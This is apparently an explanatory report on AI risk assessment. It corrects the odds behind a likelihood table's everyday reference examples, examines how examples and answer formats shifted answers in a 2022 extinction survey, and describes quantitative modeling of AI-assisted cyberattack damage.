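The basketball example is right for an average player, who makes about 78% of free throws. That player's chance of making 14 in a row is 0.78^14, or 1 in 32, which is almost exactly the middle of LL-7. But a long streak magnifies small differences in skill. A player who makes 90% has a chance of about 1 in 4 (LL-8), and one who makes 60% has about 1 in 1,300 (LL-5). The example fits only players who make between about 72% and 85% of their free throws, and many professionals are outside that range.

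Bowling shows the same effect more strongly, since a perfect game takes 12 strikes in a row. For a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, a bowler has to strike 56% to 68% of the time, which is about what professionals do. The commonly quoted odds for an average bowler, 1 in 11,500, imply a strike rate of 46%, which is already good for an amateur. At 30%, which seems closer to mediocre, the chance is 1 in 1.9 million. The example could therefore be in LL-4 or as low as LL-2, but not in LL-6.

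The golf example is wrong in the other direction. The usual estimate of an amateur's chance of a hole-in-one is 1 in 12,500 on one par-3 hole, where a good first shot reaches the green. A full round usually has four of these holes, so the chance per game is about 1 in 3,000. That is 32 times the upper limit of LL-3, and even the chance on a single hole is in LL-4.

The table's odds for the two biological examples are reasonably accurate. Hellin's rule, an old approximation from birth records, puts twins at 1 in 89 natural pregnancies and triplets at 1 in 89 × 89, or 1 in 7,921, which is just inside LL-5. Albinism affects roughly 1 person in 17,000 to 20,000 in Europe and North America, but estimates for Tanzania are around 1 in 1,400, which would be LL-5.

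The rate of dinosaur-killing asteroid impacts isn't known well enough to place the example with confidence. The last one was 66 million years ago, and a common estimate of the long-run rate is one per 100 million years, exactly at the bottom of LL-1. A slightly lower rate would put the example in the gap between LL-1 and LL-0. Astronomers have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids of that size and know of none that will hit Earth in the next century. The chance for next year is therefore much lower than the long-run average, and "a given year" could mean next year or an average year.

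### Which way the errors push a rating

An assessor who judges a harm to be about as likely as an example will give it that example's level. The rating will be too high if the example is less likely than its level indicates, and too low if it is more likely.

Five of the seven wrong examples make ratings too high. A harm as likely as a home run, seven heads or a straight flush would be rated one level too high. A harm as likely as the three double sixes would be rated two levels too high, and one as likely as the perfect bowling game two to four levels too high. The other two examples make ratings too low, four of a kind by one level and the hole-in-one by two.

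An error of two likelihood levels can change the risk level in the matrix by two. Suppose a harm would kill at least 20 people. If the harm is as likely as an amateur's hole-in-one, the correct likelihood level is LL-5 and the risk level is 3, but an assessor who follows the table will choose LL-3 and get a risk level of 1. If it is as likely as three double sixes, the correct risk level is 2, but the table leads to a 4. The first harm is about 15 times more likely than the second, yet an assessor who follows the table will give it the lower rating.

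This assumes that the assessor roughly knows the example's true odds. Someone who knows nothing about golf may accept that the odds of a hole-in-one are 1 in 100,000. That person can still rate the harm correctly by using the numbers, but will be left with a false belief about the odds of a hole-in-one.

When the assessor already has a number, a good defense of the table is that the printed limits define each level and the examples only illustrate them. If tests and misuse reports suggest a probability of 1 in 3,000, the harm is in LL-5 regardless of the triplets example.

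This answer is weaker for harms without a numerical estimate, which are the main reason to have examples. Assessors using the framework choose an initial level from the evidence and from "deltas from reference examples", meaning how much more or less likely the harm seems than the example. An error in an example therefore carries directly into the rating. PRA for AI also includes the reference examples in the workbook's standard tables, so assessors will have them at hand.

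Seven heads, the home run, four of a kind and the straight flush are within a factor of eight of the level where the table lists them, and seven heads is within a factor of 1.3. Most guesses about unprecedented harms are probably less accurate than that. The double sixes, the bowler and the hole-in-one are off by more than a factor of ten.

A wrong example can also push every assessor's rating the same way, because the whole team reads the same table. When one assessor guesses too high and another too low, they can discuss it and meet somewhere in between, but if they all make the same error, their agreement would look like evidence that the rating is sound.

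### Which lottery?

A player of the UK's Lotto chooses six numbers from 59. There are 45,057,474 ways to do that, so one ticket has about a 1 in 45 million chance of matching all six, which is well within LL-1. The older version, with 49 numbers, had odds of about 1 in 14 million and would also have fitted.

Powerball players choose five numbers from 69 and one more from a separate set of 26. There are 11,238,513 × 26 possible combinations, or about 292 million. A ticket's chance of winning the jackpot is therefore about 1 in 292 million, which is in the gap between LL-1 and LL-0, so the jackpot has no level. The same is true of the EuroMillions jackpot, at about 1 in 140 million, and of the Powerball odds that Ritchie used in 2005.

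The lotteries that don't fit are therefore the ones with the largest jackpots, which grow so large because they are hard to win. Most American readers would take "a major lottery" to mean Powerball or Mega Millions, which has similar odds. This matters little in practice, since an assessor who matches a harm to Powerball will presumably choose LL-1 as the nearest level. Naming the UK Lotto and printing its odds would fix the example.

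A single lottery ticket almost never wins, but players buy so many tickets that somebody wins fairly often, and the winners are on the news. An assessor who thinks of those winners could easily overestimate the chance that a single ticket wins.

### Struck or killed by lightning

Lightning is probably the most popular everyday example of a rare event, but its odds vary. The National Weather Service starts from an average of 27 reported deaths a year in the US from 2009 to 2018. About 10% of people struck by lightning die, so it adds an estimated 243 injuries, for a total of 270 victims a year. Dividing the population of 330 million by 270 gives odds of being struck of 1 in 1,222,000 a year, or 1 in 15,300 over an 80-year lifetime.

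The table below compares these with the other lightning figures in this area. The odds of death in the third and fourth rows are based on the Weather Service's figure of 27 deaths.

| Figure from | What lightning does | Where and how long | Odds | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Weather Service | Strikes a person | US, one year | 1 in 1.2 million | LL-2 |
| National Weather Service | Strikes a person | US, 80 years | 1 in 15,300 | LL-4 |
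| National Weather Service | Kills a person | US, one year | 1 in 12 million | LL-1 |
| National Weather Service | Kills a person | US, 80 years | 1 in 153,000 | LL-3 |
| Ritchie | Strikes a person | US, one year | 1 in 280,000 | LL-3 |
| Calman and Royston | Kills a person | Britain, one year | 1 in 10 million | Between LL-2 and LL-1 |
| 2022 extinction survey | Kills a person | One lifetime | 1 in 300,000 | LL-3 |

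One agency's figures for one country put lightning in four different levels. The highest and lowest likelihoods differ by a factor of 800, and "1 in a million, like lightning" could refer to any of these figures.

The figures also differ when they describe the same event. Ritchie's estimate of the chance of being struck is more than four times the Weather Service's, because Ritchie used the National Lightning Safety Institute's estimate of 1,000 victims a year. The averaging period also matters. Lightning killed an average of 43 Americans a year from 1989 to 2018. If one in ten victims dies, that means 430 victims a year, or about 1 in 770,000 in a population of 330 million. That chance is in LL-3, so the table's example is right only with the more recent average.

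Other published lightning odds are close to the Weather Service's. Inside Science's *Do you know your risk?* (2018) gives 1 in 1,171,000 for a year and 1 in 14,600 for a lifetime. *Staying safe when lightning strikes*, from the public radio station WRVO, gives a lifetime figure of 1 in 12,000 and attributes it to the Weather Service. Differences of this size would not matter in the middle of a level, but the yearly figure is only about 20% from a boundary between levels.

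The 2022 extinction survey gives a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning in a lifetime. Ritchie's figure, 1 in 280,000, is close to this but is the chance of being struck in a year. If one in ten people struck dies, Ritchie's figure implies a lifetime chance of death of about 1 in 35,000, nearly nine times the survey's.

Writers also don't always distinguish between being struck by lightning and being killed by it. NZ Skeptics' *Risky Business* (1998) gives "being struck by lightning" odds of 1 in 10 million in a list of fatal risks. That matches Calman and Royston's figure for the yearly chance of being killed by lightning in Britain, but a reader who took the words literally would think strikes are about an eighth as likely as the Weather Service estimates.

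The AI framework's example is about "a random human", and most humans don't live in the US. Estimates of lightning deaths worldwide range from about 6,000 to 24,000 a year. With ten people struck for each death and a world population of 8 billion, the yearly chance of being struck is between 1 in 133,000 and 1 in 33,000. That would be LL-3 or LL-4, so read literally, the example is one or two levels too low in the table.

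Individual risk varies within a country too. In *Lightning and Your Safety*, the CDC, the US public health agency, puts the yearly odds below one in a million but warns that outdoor recreation raises them. A golfer in Florida and an office worker in Seattle have quite different risks, and neither risk matches the national average.

### What makes a good example

The surest way to avoid these problems is to use examples whose odds anyone can calculate. Nobody needs to look up the odds of a coin landing heads, and they won't change. The four wrong coin, dice and card examples show that people can still make mistakes, but a reader can find them in a few minutes, whereas checking the hole-in-one requires golf statistics and a decision about which golfers to count.

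The example should also say exactly what counts as one try. Calman and Royston wanted every statement of risk to specify the kind of harm, the population and the time period, and they singled out the period as a source of confusion. The golfer example gives its unit as "in a single game", but readers can easily overlook that a game contains four good chances of a hole-in-one.

The odds of an everyday example should vary little from person to person, as with a die roll, where they are the same for everybody. NZ Skeptics reports that John Adams, a risk expert at University College London, doubted that a simple scale of risk would be very informative, and illustrated the pitfalls with the average risk of dying in a road accident, 1 in 8,000. That average includes people who drive for a living and people who hardly leave the house.

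If the odds are uncertain, the example should be near the middle of its level on the logarithmic scale, so that it stays correct even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of three. An example with exact odds can safely be closer to a boundary, but comparing a harm with it may not show which level the harm is in. Twenty heads is only 5% less likely than the top of LL-2, so a harm that seems "about as likely as twenty heads" could just as well be in LL-3.

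Finally, the comparison adds nothing to the number unless people have some feel for how likely the event is. Four of the sixteen examples are about sport and three are about poker, so an assessor who follows neither has to rely on the other nine. Familiarity with the activity is not enough, since many people who have played golf have no idea how often amateurs make a hole-in-one.

### Where the rules conflict

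People don't have a feel for most of the events that have exact odds. A night drive on ice feels dangerous, but the odds of an accident depend on the driver, the car and the road.

The conflict gets worse lower down the scale, where hardly anyone has experience of the events. A keen card player who is dealt 100 five-card hands a week for 50 years gets 260,000 hands. On average, that many hands would include about 62 fours of a kind, three or four straight flushes and 0.4 royal flushes. The player will be familiar with four of a kind but will probably never be dealt a royal flush.

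The probability of a run of heads is exact and halves with each extra flip, so coin flips can illustrate almost any point on the scale. But they convey very little, because 18 heads in a row and 22 heads in a row both just seem impossible, even though the first is 16 times more likely.

Measurements, such as one drop in 70 litres (about one in a million), are a possible compromise. The Open University considers these analogies even better than comparisons with familiar risks. The odds they illustrate are easy to check and don't depend on the person. Community sizes have similar advantages, and designers can use them without example risks. IMI PROTECT notes that the column of example risks on the community scale "may or may not be helpful".

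Examples with exact odds are better for the AI table, even if they are less vivid, because assessors use the examples to arrive at a level. A vivid comparison that is off by a factor of two does less harm in a public warning, where the number is printed beside it.

### A corrected set

The smallest fix is to move six examples and delete one. Four of a kind and the straight flush would swap levels, the home run would move to LL-7, seven heads to LL-6, the double sixes to LL-4 and the hole-in-one to LL-5. The mediocre bowler would be deleted because no single level fits every mediocre bowler. If the lottery were also specified as the UK Lotto, each level would have at least one correct example.

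Replacing the examples that depend on skill, country or biology would be a better fix. In the set below, one column uses games of chance. The other gives the chance that a moment a computer picks at random from an ordinary year falls within a period chosen beforehand.

| Level | Game of chance, one try | Odds | The random moment falls | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL-8 | A 5 or a 6 with one die | 1 in 3 | On a weekend | about 1 in 3.5 |
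| LL-7 | A double six with two dice | 1 in 36 | On the first day of a month | about 1 in 30 |
| LL-6 | Three 6s with three dice | 1 in 216 | On a particular person's birthday | 1 in 365 |
| LL-5 | Four of a kind in five cards | 1 in 4,165 | In a given three hours | 1 in 2,920 |
| LL-4 | Three double sixes in a row | 1 in 46,656 | In a given quarter of an hour | 1 in 35,040 |
| LL-3 | A royal flush in five cards | 1 in 649,740 | In a given two minutes | 1 in 262,800 |
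| LL-2 | 22 heads in a row | 1 in 4.2 million | In a given ten seconds | 1 in 3.2 million |
| LL-1 | The UK Lotto jackpot with one ticket | 1 in 45 million | In a given second | 1 in 31.5 million |

Every game's odds are within a factor of about two of the middle of its level, and every moment's are within about 20%. The moments also have the advantage of using the same kind of comparison at every level. Most people know how long two minutes or ten seconds is, and can see how small each is next to a year.

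Neither column conveys a sense of danger, and nobody has tested whether assessors would rate harms more accurately with this set of examples than with the original one. To convey danger, a table could add a real hazard at some levels, as long as it states the place and period the figure covers. For example, lightning struck an average of about 1 in 1.2 million people in the US each year from 2009 to 2018.

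## The extinction survey in which reference examples accompanied far lower answers

Even an example with the right odds can change people's answers. In a 2022 survey about human extinction, the median answer fell by a factor of 750,000 when people saw a list of reference examples and gave odds instead of percentages. The survey changed both at once, so it doesn't show how much of the drop the examples caused, but other studies give some idea.

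### The same people, asked twice

The survey accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 and offered money for persuading other participants, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views.

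The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in research. Their median answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. In the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director recalls wondering whether the institute had learned anything from asking the superforecasters and experts.

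The institute then gave the same members of the public a list of ten events and their odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time, people had to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk.

| Group | Form of the answer | Human extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
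|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts | Percentage | 6% | 3% (AI experts) |
| Public, first survey | Percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Public, follow-up | "1 in X", with ten examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. In a world of 8 billion people, that reduces expected deaths from 160 million to about 270. On the AI framework's likelihood table, the answers moved from LL-7 to LL-1, but the risk level would fall only from 9 to 6.

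Probably few people calculated the second set of answers. At the long-run rate of one dinosaur-killing asteroid per 100 million years, the chance of a hit before 2100 is about 1 in 1.3 million. The median answer for extinction from all causes was about one-twelfth of that. A well-informed person could still defend it, since the asteroid risk this century is below the long-run average and some people might survive an impact. But they would also have to believe that nuclear war, pandemics and AI add almost nothing to the risk.

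People's view of how AI compares with other dangers seems to have changed much less between the two surveys than their view of how big each danger is. The median for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes in the first survey and half in the follow-up. The ratio of two medians is a crude measure, and people who gave the same tiny number to everything would push it towards one.

### Odds against percentages

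Readers of the institute's announcement argued about the cause. One called the result very strong evidence of anchoring and thought anchoring could push answers up as well as down, because asking for a percentage also suggests a range of answers, from 1 to 99. On this view, the 5% answer was no more trustworthy than the 1 in 15 million answer.

The same reader expected most of the effect to remain even with very few examples. People usually see percentages in forecasts of fairly likely events, such as a party winning an election, and see long odds in discussions of lotteries. To this reader, a 0.1% chance of extinction felt like a low estimate and a 1 in 1,000 chance like a high one, although the two are equal.

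Some research supports this intuition. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find a "5% chance" less risky than "1 in 20 people". Someone who would express their worry as 5% would therefore need longer odds than 1 in 20 to express the same worry in that form. That explains the direction of the change, but probably not its size. A person might feel as worried about 1 in 40 as about 5%, but is unlikely to feel as worried about 1 in 15 million.

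The answer format also affects which numbers are easy to write. As a percentage, the follow-up's median answer is 0.0000067%, and most people would round that to zero or stop at around 0.1%. Writing it as odds only requires a few more zeros at the end of a whole number. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* suggests that, for this reason, frequencies may be more useful than percentages for probabilities below 1%.

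It also advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X, which people have to do when they use a list running from 1 in 2 to 1 in 10 million. Persoskie and Downs's risk-ladder experiments showed that the format alone can matter a lot.

### What a single example can do

Another reader disagreed and offered a small bet that the many rare examples had more influence than the switch to odds. The best evidence for this view is much older than the tournament. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) tested how well people know how many Americans die from each of 41 causes, from smallpox (nobody) to all diseases together.

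In one of their experiments, people learned the yearly death toll for one cause and then estimated the tolls for the other 40. One group learned that about 50,000 people a year died in motor vehicle accidents, and another learned that about 1,000 died from electrocution. Both figures were accurate and both groups answered in deaths per year, so only the example differed. The motor accident group generally gave higher estimates for the other causes.

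This is a cleaner test than the extinction survey, and it shows that a true and fairly neutral example can shift people's answers towards it. But the effect would have to be far stronger to explain the whole drop in the survey. The two examples were 50 times apart, so estimates that moved in full proportion to them would have differed by a factor of 50, whereas answers in the survey fell by a factor of 750,000.

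Examples may well move estimates more on a question about extinction. Everyone has heard of people dying from cancer or in car crashes, which limits how far an example can move their estimates of those risks, but nobody has similar experience of human extinction. The survey's examples also covered a much wider range of probabilities, including events thousands of times less likely than anything most people had in mind when they wrote 5%.

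*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* also helps explain why the public's view of AI relative to other dangers changed so little. In another experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, were given pairs of causes of death and asked which killed more people and how many times more. People could usually pick the bigger killer if it caused at least twice as many deaths, but their ratios were often far off. Motor accidents killed 1.4 times as many people as diabetes, but the students' average answer was 356 times.

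The students also got some comparisons backwards. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of them knew that strokes killed more, and on average they thought accidents killed 25 times as many. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that people judge how common a cause of death is partly by how easily they can remember or imagine it. Accidents are in the news far more often than strokes. The same habit could make AI extinction seem likely to someone who has seen many films about it, whatever examples are on the form.

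Warning people about these biases doesn't seem to be enough. In the last experiment of the series, Lichtenstein and colleagues told people what kinds of errors to expect and asked them to avoid making them, but their estimates didn't improve. Adding an anchoring warning to a risk assessment form is therefore unlikely to help much.

A poll about AI may have accidentally tested the same thing. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a poll in which Americans gave the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered", read an argument that AI is dangerous, and answered again. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising people's answers. It included the claim that many experts put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5%. The median answer in the poll was 11%, and a reader commenting on the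 LessWrong copy of the piece pointed out that people who started above 5% would naturally come down.

A person who knows little about AI risk has a good reason to move towards an expert's estimate, because it is evidence about that risk, so doing so isn't necessarily a bias. The odds of dying from lightning contain no information about AI. If seeing them changes someone's estimate, it must be because the person uses numbers differently afterwards or takes the odds as a hint about what kind of answer is expected.

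### Picking the lowest number on the list

Some people in the extinction survey may not have meant their answers as probabilities. In further work that Karger describes, the institute removed the rarest examples from the list and asked the public again. Several people chose the lowest number shown, whatever it was. Karger thought they could be badly calibrated, or just trying to say that the risk was very low.

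This kind of answer depends on the list of examples. If the rarest event has odds of 1 in 10 million, a person who thinks extinction is "as unlikely as it gets" will write something close to that. The median answer, 1 in 15 million, was slightly lower than the odds given for a newborn becoming president. If the list stopped at 1 in 10,000, the same person with the same opinion might write 1 in 10,000, a risk a thousand times higher than 1 in 10 million.

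People do this in percentages too. Karger recounts that a *New York Times* podcast asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction. Khan wanted to be optimistic but, when asked whether that meant zero, said it was not zero but maybe 15%. Khan apparently meant "probably not", yet 15% is three times the public's median for extinction from all causes.

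In the AI Impacts poll, the answer format had a similar effect. Some people typed an answer into a box, some used a slider, and some clicked a button for a range such as 5 to 25%. All three groups answered in percentages and saw no reference examples, but the group that used buttons gave substantially lower answers. Nathan Young, who worked on the poll, suggested that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1 to 5%" made low answers seem more acceptable, and the article offers the same explanation.

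Part of that difference could come from the arithmetic, because for some of its results AI Impacts counted each button as roughly the geometric mean of its range. A person who would have typed 20% but clicked "5 to 25%" would count as 11%. The result is only suggestive, since the main round had about 500 people and AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy". The poll's 11% median is also not comparable with the extinction survey's 2%, because "substantially disempowered" covers much more than extinction and the poll set no date.

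If the choice of buttons does affect answers, the AI framework's table is likely to lower ratings. Seven of its nine levels are below 1 in 100, and the middle one, LL-4, is at most 1 in 10,000. Someone who treats the middle of the form as a normal amount of risk will give a very low probability without intending to. The lowest number on the extinction survey's list belonged to something that does happen, whereas the table's lowest level, LL-0, is for impossible events. Someone who wants to say "as unlikely as it gets" will choose LL-0, and the risk level will be zero.

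The framework's assessors should be less easily swayed by the reference examples than the public when they have evidence for a step. Someone who knows that attackers often get past a filter is unlikely to choose a low level because the scale explains it with a poker hand. The risk of being swayed is greatest for steps with no evidence.

### Would experts have moved as far?

The public's results raise the question of whether the tournament's superforecasters and experts would also have given lower answers after seeing the list of rare events. They too had answered in percentages without the list, and their medians were close to the public's first answers. Karger said it should give people pause that a group with roughly the same numbers had cut them so drastically after seeing the examples.

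A member of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity under the announcement, thought the tournament's participants were less affected than the public. Most of the experts already had considered views, so the wording of a question was less likely to influence them. Superforecasters are used to working with probabilities, so a switch from percentages to odds should confuse them less. The staff member added that the team had considered several effects of wording when designing the tournament but hadn't spent much time on this one, and that its size surprised them.

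The reader who had raised the issue accepted both points but replied that "less" could still be a lot. If odds and examples lowered the public's answers by six orders of magnitude, they might lower the superforecasters' by three and the experts' by four. The reader wondered whether people would have quoted experts as putting the risk from AI at 1 in 50,000 instead of 2% if the survey had used a different form.

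With those invented figures, the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI, divided by a thousand, becomes about 1 in 260,000, and the AI experts' 3%, divided by ten thousand, becomes about 1 in 330,000. The experts would then look slightly less worried than the superforecasters, although their greater worry about AI was one of the tournament's main findings. There is no evidence that this would happen, but nobody had tested it by September 2024, when Karger said the institute might try the examples on superforecasters or experts.

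The staff member's argument is probably right for experts who have spent years on the subject. Someone who reached 10% through specific steps has to find a fault in one of them before moving to 1 in a million. The argument is less convincing for experts who were rating dangers outside their own field. It also doesn't show that superforecasters agree on what a very small probability is. In the tournament's published data, their individual answers for AI extinction by 2100 differ by up to eleven orders of magnitude, so some of them clearly gave tiny numbers even when answering in percentages.

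### Lower, but not necessarily better

The institute showed people the examples hoping to improve their answers. Karger thought that people who write down a small number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. If so, the first answers were mistaken, and the examples helped people say what they meant.

Karger demonstrated this on the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, by asking for the chance that a person in the US will die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million. Karger then mentioned that the chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning, because some people are allergic, and changed the guess to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000, so the error shrank from a factor of at least 20 to 1.4.

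Here the example raised the estimate, and it helped because Rodriguez knew something that connected the two risks. Karger cautioned that one success doesn't show that examples help on average. The reasoning could also have gone wrong, since lightning killed about twice as many Americans as venomous bites and stings in Lichtenstein and colleagues' figures for 1968 to 1973. It is hard to think of a fact like the allergies that would connect lightning to extinction caused by AI.

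Other research suggests that people's first answers about rare events tend to be too high. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people overestimate the rarest causes of death and underestimate the most common. Morris (2023), in the post *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, writes that people mostly ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight once somebody asks about them. If that is right, simply asking about extinction could produce answers like 5%.

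A lower answer is a correction only if the event is rare. This limits the support that the reduced overestimates in Persoskie and Downs' experiments also seem to give the second set of answers. A list of rare events will help someone who thinks the chance of dying from a sting is 5%, because that estimate is too high. If the true chance of an AI catastrophe were 5%, the same list would make a good estimate much worse. Researchers can check the answer for stings against death records, but they don't already know whether AI extinction is rare, which is what the survey was trying to find out.

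Neither the first survey's 5% nor the follow-up's far lower answer is therefore good evidence of the actual risk. The follow-up does show that most people don't have a stable number in mind. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* mentions one cautious response to forecasts this unstable. Supporters of the precautionary principle say that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, a government should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger. Applied to the survey, that rule would mean planning for 5%, and so relying heavily on an answer that the same people later replaced with 1 in 15 million.

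### An experiment to separate the causes

The extinction survey tried only two of the six combinations in the table below.

| Examples on the form | Answer as a percentage | Answer as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | Not tried |
| Common events only | Not tried | Not tried |
| Common and rare events | Not tried | 1 in 15 million |

A reader of the announcement proposed adding two of the missing groups. One would answer in percentages and see the rare examples in that format, such as 0.0003% for dying from lightning. The other would answer in odds but see only fairly common events, ending with a 1 in 100 lifetime chance of dying in a car accident. The group answering in odds would still give very low answers if the format caused most of the drop, whereas the group answering in percentages would give very low answers if the rare examples did.

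It would be better to run all six groups and assign new people to them at random. In the original survey, everyone answered in percentages first, and being asked the same question again may have made some people think their first answer was wrong. Comparing the two groups with no examples would show the effect of the format, while comparing groups that share a format but see different lists would show the effect of the examples. The examples' effect could also depend on the format, since rare examples may only have much influence when people can easily write very small numbers.

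This would not need more people than the institute already had. Suppose individual answers have a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. With 152 people in each of the six groups, which adds up to 912, the difference between two groups' average logarithms would be accurate to within about 0.7 orders of magnitude, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is easily enough to find the cause of a drop of nearly six. (Answers of exactly zero have no logarithm, so the researchers would have to count them separately.)

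The experiment should also vary where the list of answers ends, to find the people who just pick the lowest number. One list could stop at 1 in 10,000 and an otherwise identical one at 1 in 10 million. Someone who really estimates 1 in 500 should give that answer on both. If the median is lower on the second list, the answers reflect the list's range rather than people's estimates of the risk.

None of these comparisons would show which form gives more accurate answers. To test that, each group would also have to estimate events with known odds, including some that are not rare. A good list of examples would bring estimates for stings closer to 1 in 50,000 without lowering estimates for a risk of 5%. In a test of only rare events, a list that lowered every estimate would also look helpful.

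The institute has worked on parts of this. The 2023 post proposed testing whether top forecasters give consistent answers about tiny probabilities, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true odds. It also proposed asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than a comparison such as being struck by lightning. By September 2024, Karger's colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on low and medium probabilities. Some ways of asking seemed to produce more accurate forecasts, but only a few hundred people had taken part and Karger didn't know whether the result would last.

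Superforecasters and experts would need their own trial, and there are few of them. A trial could split the tournament's 89 superforecasters into two groups, one given percentages and no examples and the other given odds and ten examples. On the same assumption, it would measure the difference to within about 1.3 orders of magnitude, which is enough to detect a thousandfold drop like the one the reader imagined, but not a fivefold one.

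In a comment on Morris's post, Stan Pinsent suggested first asking people for an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then having them narrow it down. Likelihood bands work this way, and Pinsent pointed out that people wouldn't need to know how often lightning strikes. They would still see a list of numbers, so the researchers would have to check whether adding more low bands lowers the answers, as the low buttons seemed to in the AI Impacts poll.

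Pinsent also suggested showing people their answers in another form and letting them revise. Someone who wrote 2% for AI extinction could learn that this is 1 in 50, a little less likely than a double six, and someone who wrote 1 in 30 million could learn that this is less likely than a given newborn becoming president. People who really believe their number will keep it after seeing the comparison.

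## Estimating AI-enabled harms with numbers instead of bands

Pinsent's question would start with a band and end with a number. Some researchers already estimate numbers for AI-enabled harms without starting from a band. They model cyberattacks step by step, ask experts for the chance of an epidemic, or extrapolate from tests of AI models. These estimates can show changes too small to move a harm into another band, though several are uncertain by more than a band's width.

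### Cyberattacks in dollars a year

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to calculate how much damage AI adds to a given kind of attack. The lead researchers work at an organisation called SaferAI. Like Wisakanto and colleagues, they split a scenario into steps and estimate a conditional probability for each. But their experts give numbers with ranges instead of choosing bands, and for cyberattacks the result is a yearly loss in dollars:

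expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 50 groups each make four attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $2 million a year. Because this calculation includes the number of attempts, readers are less likely to mistake the chance per attempt for the chance per year, which is easy to do with the AI likelihood table.

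The researchers first estimate each factor for attackers who get no real help from AI, using past attack rates, case studies and a review by an expert. To test the review, they gave a cybersecurity expert a scenario with twelve probabilities. They had raised one from 50% to 85% and another from 70% to 90%, lowered a third from 90% to 25%, and written new reasons to match. The expert, who knew that some values might be false, objected to all three changed values.

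All six of those percentages are in LL-8, the top level of the AI framework's table, so a reviewer who saw only levels would have found nothing to object to. If all we knew about twelve steps was that each was in LL-8, their product could be anywhere from 1 in 1 trillion to certain.

The calculation accounts for AI through benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench, for example, has 40 problems like those in hacking contests, and the fastest human team's time on each is a rough measure of its difficulty. Experts imagine an AI model that reliably solves every problem up to a certain difficulty and usually fails on harder ones, then estimate how often attackers with that model would succeed at a step. Their estimates for about five difficulty levels give a curve that relates test results to the probability that the step succeeds. When a new model comes out, anyone can look up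 its score on the curve without asking the experts again.

For each estimate, the experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They discuss their reasons as a group and then answer again. This can take up to a month of part-time work for one scenario, so Murray and colleagues also had a language model play the parts of five cybersecurity experts and averaged its answers.

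### Carrying the ranges through

A computer simulation combines the experts' answers. In each round, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies them. After many rounds, the results show how likely different amounts of yearly damage are. Taking all the values in a round from the same expert keeps related errors together, such as those in the hospital scenario.

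For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, the average of an expert's distribution comes from the lowest value *a*, the best guess *m* and the highest value *b*:

average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose an expert's best guess is 20 attackers and the distribution runs from 10 to 100. The average is about 32, roughly 60% higher than the best guess, because the range extends much further above 20 than below it. Multiplying the best guesses would leave out this difference.

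Murray and colleagues expect the method to understate the total when a few attacks do enormous damage, because its ranges reflect uncertainty about the average attack, not variation between attacks. They would model such extreme losses separately. The method also leaves out some connections between factors. If attacks became more likely to succeed, more people would presumably attempt them, but the simulation doesn't link the two.

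### What the cyber models showed

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack. For seven of them, the expected damage was higher with the best AI models of October 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in the benchmarks. In some scenarios AI mostly added attackers, and in others it mostly raised the chance of success or the damage.

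In the other two scenarios, espionage by top state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI seemed to reduce the damage. The language model's explanation was that current AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way. But part of the drop came from the calculation, because the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the no-AI estimates. If the range around a best guess of 20 attackers shrinks from 10–100 to 15–25, the average falls from 32 to 20 even though the best guess hasn't changed. The same shift in three factors would cut the expected damage by three-quarters.

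Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 people, and nine took part. The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and its estimate of the total increase in risk could differ from theirs by more than a factor of ten. Using simulated experts instead of human ones can therefore change the estimated risk by more than the width of a likelihood band.

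The human total also depended heavily on a few high draws. Its average, the figure a headline would report, was above the middle half of the simulated results, so most rounds gave a lower total.

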